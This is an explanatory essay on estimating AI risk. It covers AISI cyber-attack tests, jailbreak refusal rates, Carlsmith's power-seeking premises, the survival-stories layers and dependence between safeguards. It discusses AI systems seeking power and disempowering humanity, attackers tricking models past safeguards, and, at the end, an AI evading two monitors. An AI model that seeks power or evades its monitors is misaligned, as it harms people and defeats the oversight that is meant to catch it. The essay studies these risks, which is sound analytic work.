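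| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment | Harmless if the claim is about networks of this kind | Unclear, because real companies have more defences but also more weak points |

The lack of a security team is the most important gap for the second conclusion. To see how much it could matter, suppose defenders are equally likely to catch and remove an intruder in any hour, and take *D* hours on average. An attack that takes *T* hours then succeeds with probability e^(−*T*/*D*). The table uses the median times from AISI's test for *T* and invented values for *D*.

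| Average time before defenders stop an intruder | GPT-6 Astra succeeds | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 55% | 81% |
| 1 day | 17% | 53% |
| 4 hours | 0.002% | 2% |

Slow defenders reduce the risk, and fast ones nearly remove it for a single company. But someone who used GPT-6.2 Astra to attack 50 companies with four-hour defenders would break into about one of them on average, for at most $8,400. A conclusion about one well-run company may therefore depend on the absence of defenders, but a conclusion about companies in general is much less likely to depend on it. The calculation also ignores that an attacker could work slowly to avoid notice, and that defenders who catch one attack could warn other companies.

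The effect of the safeguards also depends on how many times an attacker must trick the model. OpenAI reports that, in tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, 20 independent attempts succeed at least once 83% of the time, which is enough if one successful trick unlocks help with a whole attack, but almost no long attack succeeds if every request needs its own trick. OpenAI also monitors accounts, which could stop someone who keeps trying. None of these safeguards would hinder a thief who could run the stolen model without monitoring and remove its refusals.

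AISI said that its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models' cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach this threshold by devising and carrying out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The definition doesn't mention active defenders, so leaving them out of the tests doesn't undermine the rating, but it does mean that the rating doesn't prove the models can defeat a company's security team.

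AISI could settle much of this by correcting the starting error and adding human or AI defenders, testing each change separately and then both together. The combined test matters because the outer defences might delay the models long enough for a security team to stop them. Another experiment should give the models to human attackers, because AISI did not measure how much the models would help a person. Human guidance, larger budgets or better supporting software could each make the attacks more successful, so the December result isn't an upper limit either.

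### Better AI or more searching?

In April 2026, Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview so dangerous that it gave the model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, to help them secure their software. Sceptics replied that the company was exaggerating when it claimed a leap in hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding software flaws from exploiting flaws already found.

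The evidence on exploiting flaws was clear. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to exploit flaws, and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. An early version of the model differed little from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as some sceptics had found, but the version Anthropic gave to the selected organisations was much stronger.

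The rise in recorded security flaws could reflect more searching rather than a more capable model. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Project Glasswing had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so people were searching much harder than before. The May figure is 3.6 times the 2025 level, and the organisations would have reached it with an older model if they had searched 3.6 times as much and found flaws at the same rate.

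Leaving out search effort therefore matters if someone uses the graph to show that the new model is better at finding flaws, but not if they conclude only that organisations were finding far more flaws.

Epoch AI thinks earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and cites curl, heavily checked software in which the new model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This case is hard to interpret, because even a much better model would find little if few flaws remained. A fair experiment would give old and new models the same budget to search the same code, which should contain flaws that researchers know about but the models have never seen. It should also record how long people spend checking the results, since Epoch AI thinks the new model's main advantages in finding flaws are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious.

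### Attacks on real organisations

Records of real attacks include the defenders, careless employees and old equipment that laboratory tests leave out. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

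These attacks were quite unlike the ones on Zero Energy. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new abilities. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and the attackers often used cheap open models instead of the most advanced ones. AI models from four leading companies had also reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details, including passwords.

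Better reporting or more active criminals could explain part of the rise, so it does not cleanly measure AI's effect. But it suggests that a threat model focused on original attacks against hardened networks omits a more common route to harm. Cheap AI can try familiar attacks on a very large number of organisations, many of which have weaker defences than Zero Energy.

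## Multiplying probabilities to estimate total risk

A biology trial or a simulated network can measure one or two of the steps that lead to a catastrophe, but estimating the total risk requires combining many steps, most of which nobody has measured. The usual method is to list the steps, estimate the probability of each one given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities.

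For two events, the rule is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). If there is a 30% chance of rain and a 50% chance that rain would stop a match, there is a 15% chance that rain stops the match. The rule is a theorem, so anyone who disputes an estimate made this way must dispute its probabilities or its list of steps.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the supposition that the earlier ones were true. A group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, later did the same, as Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting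 the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
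| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **0.2%** |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate of the total risk to more than 10%. Progress since then makes the first premise look much more likely than 65%, but raising its probability to 100% and keeping the others unchanged increases the original product to only 7.9%.

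Splitting up the risk makes it easier to see where the estimates in the table differ. Carlsmith and the superforecasters nearly agree on the first four premises combined, at 13.5% and 10.4%, but they give the last two combined 38% and 2%. So the main factual disagreement is about whether people could still contain AI after a trillion-dollar disaster. Carlsmith thinks product recalls, new laws or international bans might be enough, while the superforecasters are much more confident that something would be. The sixth premise is partly a question of ethics, and Carlsmith is less inclined to defer to forecasters on it.

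The superforecasters' direct estimate of the total was 1%, five times the product. They may have been inconsistent, but the gap could also arise because the product of medians can differ from the median of products. Suppose three forecasters assign two premises probabilities of 10% and 90%, 20% and 20%, and 90% and 10%, respectively. Their products are 9%, 4% and 9%, so the median product is 9%. But the median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%.

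### Four survival stories

Carlsmith asks what would have to go wrong. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, ask what could save humanity, and describe four possibilities:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
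- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They treat these as layers in a "Swiss cheese" model from accident prevention. Every layer has holes, and an accident happens only if something gets through all of them, so AI destroys humanity only if all four layers fail. "Destroys" here includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, and the period covered is a few thousand years, so the results are not comparable with Carlsmith's estimate for 2070.

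Each figure in the table except the last column is the chance that a layer works if the earlier ones have failed.

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | AI destroys humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
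| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's final figure is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although they differ by a factor of only nine on each layer. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonable and the risk is significant, "say at least 5%".

That threshold is less secure than they suggest. Someone who gives each of the four layers a 70% chance gets a total risk of 0.8%, yet is much less confident than the strong optimist. They also argue that a person who gives the two plateaus an 80% chance between them needs at least 75% confidence in alignment or oversight to keep the risk below 5%, and they call such attitudes "quite strong". But the same opinion sounds more cautious when stated layer by layer, since a 55% chance for each plateau gives about 80% together, and a 50% chance each for alignment and oversight gives 75%.

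### What dependence does to the answer

Suppose four safeguards each fail with probability 0.5. If their failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If their failures are perfectly correlated, so that the safeguards all work or all fail together, the chance is 50%.

Most real cases probably lie between these two. In the table, one common factor, such as how seriously a company takes safety, makes all four safeguards work or fail together in some share of cases, and the safeguards are independent in the rest. Each safeguard's own failure rate stays fixed.

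| Share of cases in which a common factor decides | All four fail, if each fails 50% of the time | All four fail, if each fails 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.25% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 10.6% | 1.0% |
| 25% | 17.2% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 50% | 10% |

Dependence between safeguards matters most when the safeguards are reliable. If each fails 10% of the time, a common factor that operates in a tenth of cases makes total failure about a hundred times as likely as it would be if they failed independently. Dependence can also make total failure less likely than if the safeguards were independent, for example when companies that distrust one safeguard strengthen another.

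Conditional probabilities account for the dependence between safeguards. In the 25% row of the middle column, the first safeguard fails 50% of the time. Once the first has failed, the second fails 62.5% of the time. The third then fails 70% of the time and the fourth 78.6%, each given that all the earlier ones have failed. Multiplying these gives the correct 17.2%. The probabilities rise because each failure is evidence that the common factor is bad. Carlsmith, and Cappelen and colleagues, both ask for conditional probabilities, so they do not assume independence.

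Conditional probabilities are hard to judge. Suppose a woman has two alarm clocks that run on mains electricity. Each fails on 2% of mornings, half the time because of a power cut. Multiplying 2% by 2% gives an estimate that both will fail on one morning in 2,500. But if one clock has failed, there is a 50% chance that the power is off, so the other will fail about half the time, and both will fail on about one morning in a hundred. To get this right, she has to think about why the first clock failed. Similarly, a forecaster estimating whether oversight would fail after alignment has failed must imagine how alignment failed, in circumstances nobody has observed.

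For risks that recur, assuming independence instead raises the estimate of total risk. Cappelen and colleagues argue that oversight would have to be nearly perfect because small risks build up over thousands of years. A risk of 0.1% a year, independent from year to year, gives a total risk of 63% over a thousand years. If the annual risk is equally likely to be zero every year or 0.2% every year, the average for one year is still 0.1%, but the total is 43%. Their argument still has force, but it is weaker if a society that gets oversight right tends to keep it right.

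### Does splitting an event into steps lower the estimate?

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls one misuse of this method the "multiple stage fallacy". His example is "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", an article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the 2016 Republican nomination. A 50% chance of clearing each hurdle gives an overall chance of less than 2%, yet Trump won the nomination. As Kaufman (2016) reports in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages by his original view of Trump, without imagining how that view would change if Trump got through the earlier ones.

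Yudkowsky also argues that people prefer middling probabilities, so a sceptic can push the estimate for anything towards zero by listing more stages. A disaster that needs ten stages, each 95% likely given the ones before, has about a 60% chance of happening, but a forecaster who won't go above 85% for any stage will put it at about 20% at most.

Carlsmith accepts that these biases are possible but adds that a conclusion can be true even when some of the premises are false, since someone might, for example, build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without strong incentives. The product is therefore a lower bound, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. But he also notes that a forecast with few steps can hide how many things have to happen. Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate about cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) an egregious example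 of the fallacy. Kaufman replied in a note added to *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that his probabilities were already conditional.

The bias also works in the other direction. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* covers estimates that add up many alternative routes to an event. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each give a total of about 10%. A forecaster who is reluctant to go below 5%, and so assigns 5% to each route, will get about 40%.

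*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith's framing is about avoiding catastrophe when it should be about reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. This can change the estimate a great deal, because moderate probabilities multiply to a low risk when the steps are required for catastrophe, but to a high risk when they are required for safety. If lasting safety needs four achievements, and a forecaster gives each an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of safety is 41% and the chance of failure is 59%.

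The criticism is a fair warning about how people choose numbers, but it doesn't show whether a particular estimate is too high or too low. A forecaster can check an estimate by working out the risk directly, as a chain of failures, and as a chain of successes, then looking for the reason if the answers differ.

### Overlapping and unknown layers

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, criticises the survival stories for treating safety as a line of separate barriers. During the Covid pandemic, people could wash their hands whether or not their government closed the border. Layers of protection against AI depend more on each other, because people will probably use AI to oversee AI.

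Suppose that half of all oversight methods need aligned AI. Once alignment has failed, those methods are useless, so oversight has a 25% chance of working instead of 50%. The moderate optimist's 6.25% becomes

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%

which is half as high again. If a third of the methods need aligned AI and another third need a ban on powerful AI, the figure is 10.4%.

Grossi accepts that the formula is unchanged. Cappelen and colleagues meant their 50% to be the chance that oversight works after alignment has failed, so a forecaster who had thought of the overlap would already have included it. But Grossi shows how easily someone can write down 50% to express ignorance and call it a conditional probability.

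A more basic objection concerns the difference between risk and uncertainty. Grossi follows the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes in using "risk" when the odds are known, as in roulette, and "uncertainty" when they are unknown or undefined. Grossi finds two kinds of uncertainty that the four-layer model leaves out.

**State-space uncertainty** is uncertainty about which possibilities exist. Cappelen and colleagues suggest adding a layer for "other survival stories". If that layer has a 50% chance of working, the moderate optimist's risk falls to 3.1%. If it instead contains four stories, each with a 50% chance of working, the risk falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible way to choose a number or even a range for the extra layer, and therefore none for the total.

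This goes a little too far, because learning that a category has four members is no reason to raise its total chance from 50% to 94%, just as dividing "shutdown" into several end states should not change what an agent does in Turner and colleagues' theorems. But Grossi is right that the model doesn't fix the number, and unknown ways for the known layers to fail would raise the risk again.

**Option uncertainty** is uncertainty about what an action will lead to. Each layer in the model either works or fails, but a failed attempt can damage later layers. In Grossi's hypothetical, governments respond to an accident by cutting AI research in the hope of a ban. Powerful AI still emerges, largely through self-improvement, and people have only outdated methods to control it.

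Suppose alignment and oversight would both fail 40% of the time if nobody attempted a ban, and an attempted ban has a 30% chance of success. If a failed attempt does no damage, attempting a ban reduces the risk from 40% to 0.7 × 40% = 28%. If a failed attempt raises the later failure rate to 60%, the risk is 0.7 × 60% = 42%, slightly higher than with no attempt. Multiplication can represent this effect, but only if the model distinguishes a ban that failed from one that nobody attempted.

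### When one success is not enough

The four-layer model also assumes that humanity is safe if any one layer works. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh doubts this, drawing on Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is an abrupt event under somebody's control, such as a nuclear war. An accumulative risk, which Vredenburgh also calls aggregative, grows as many connected systems become fragile, until a shock makes them fail together.

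Her example is a financial crisis. For decades, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from the others, so nothing seemed wrong until reserves were so low that a shock spread through the whole system. Moderately capable AI could make government, the economy and the armed forces fragile in a similar way. In that case, a plateau in AI progress would not save humanity, because the danger doesn't depend on extremely powerful AI.

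This objection changes the arithmetic as well as the story. Suppose the moderate optimist is right that all four layers fail 6.25% of the time, but accumulated fragility destroys humanity in 4% of the remaining cases. The total risk is

6.25% + 0.04 × 93.75% = 10%

Changing the four original numbers would not reveal the extra term. But Vredenburgh's argument doesn't show how large that term is, and a financial crisis is far less severe than the end of humanity.

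Accumulation also makes it less likely that an accident will lead to a ban, since there may be no warning accident before the system reaches a tipping point. And it makes caution harder to apply, because a regulator who judges AI releases one at a time may approve every one even if their combined risk is too high.

### Changing the numbers but not the structure

People tend to argue about the probabilities in these estimates rather than how the argument is divided into premises. Carlsmith tried low and high values for the six premises and got totals from about 1% to about 40%, which is a useful test of how much the total depends on those values. The superforecasters also answered questions about Carlsmith's premises. Carlsmith later rewrote the argument with three premises and got about 5% again, but had tried to keep the probabilities consistent between versions, so the agreement is only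 weak evidence that the structure doesn't matter.

A plain list of steps can miss structural features such as timing. Suppose forecasters expect an AI disaster in 2050 unless researchers solve alignment first, and expect the solution in 2055. A model with only these dates predicts disaster. If the disaster is instead equally likely in 2040, 2050 or 2060, the solution is equally likely in 2045, 2055 or 2065, and the dates are independent, the disaster comes first in six of the nine combinations. Its probability falls from 100% to 67%, although neither central date has changed. If fast AI progress brings both dates forward together, so that the solution always comes five years after the disaster, the probability is 100% again. Refining the central dates would not reveal the effect of either the uncertainty or the correlation.

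Adding dates to the model is useful when the question has a deadline, as Carlsmith's does (2070), but it also requires an assumption about what speeds up alignment research. By Levins's standard, checking that the total stays about the same when the input numbers change is only the easiest test.

### Which assumptions a pathway needs

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki borrow the idea of failure-mode analysis, an engineering method for tracing how something could fail and what might stop the failure from spreading. They give no probability of catastrophe.

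Multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors into one score for every kind of risk can hide serious dangers, because a zero for any factor makes the total risk zero. An AI system with no autonomy would count as harmless, even though a person could use it to do severe damage. A system without direct access to the outside world could also cause harm through people who act on its answers.

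Instead they distinguish pathways, including misaligned AI that acts on its own, human misuse, failures inside organisations, and competition that leads to unsafe deployment. These pathways can overlap and feed one another. For the total, they use

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × P(*E* given *C*) + P(*E* without *C*)

where *C* is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation and *E* is a permanent outcome, which may be extinction, irreversible collapse or lasting disempowerment. The last term is for outcomes such as a gradual loss of control with no disaster on the way. With invented numbers, a 10% chance of catastrophe, a 10% chance that it is permanent and a 2% chance of the gradual route give 3%. A chain of steps that runs only through the catastrophe gives 1%.

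Sienicki and Sienicki separate assumptions that are essential to a pathway from those that affect only its likelihood or severity. The assumptions concern factors such as autonomy, access, delegated authority, harmful use, oversight, containment, institutional response and the capacity to recover. Which of them matter depends on the pathway. Misuse doesn't require much autonomy. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a sudden disaster, but it becomes an existential outcome only if people permanently lose every realistic way to regain their influence.

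One acknowledged limitation of the framework is that it doesn't rank the assumptions by their effect on total risk. This makes it less useful to anyone deciding what to study first. Removing an essential assumption closes one pathway, but total risk may hardly change if another pathway accounts for most of it.

One proposed remedy is to measure narrower quantities, such as how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time and how often they can then stop it. Researchers could measure dependence between safeguards in the same way. Suppose they stage 1,000 attempts by an AI system to evade two monitors, and each monitor misses 100. If the monitors fail independently, about 10 attempts should get past both. If 60 do, the second monitor misses 60% of the attempts that the first misses. Multiplying 10% by 10% would give a 1% chance of getting past both monitors, a sixth of the measured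 6%.
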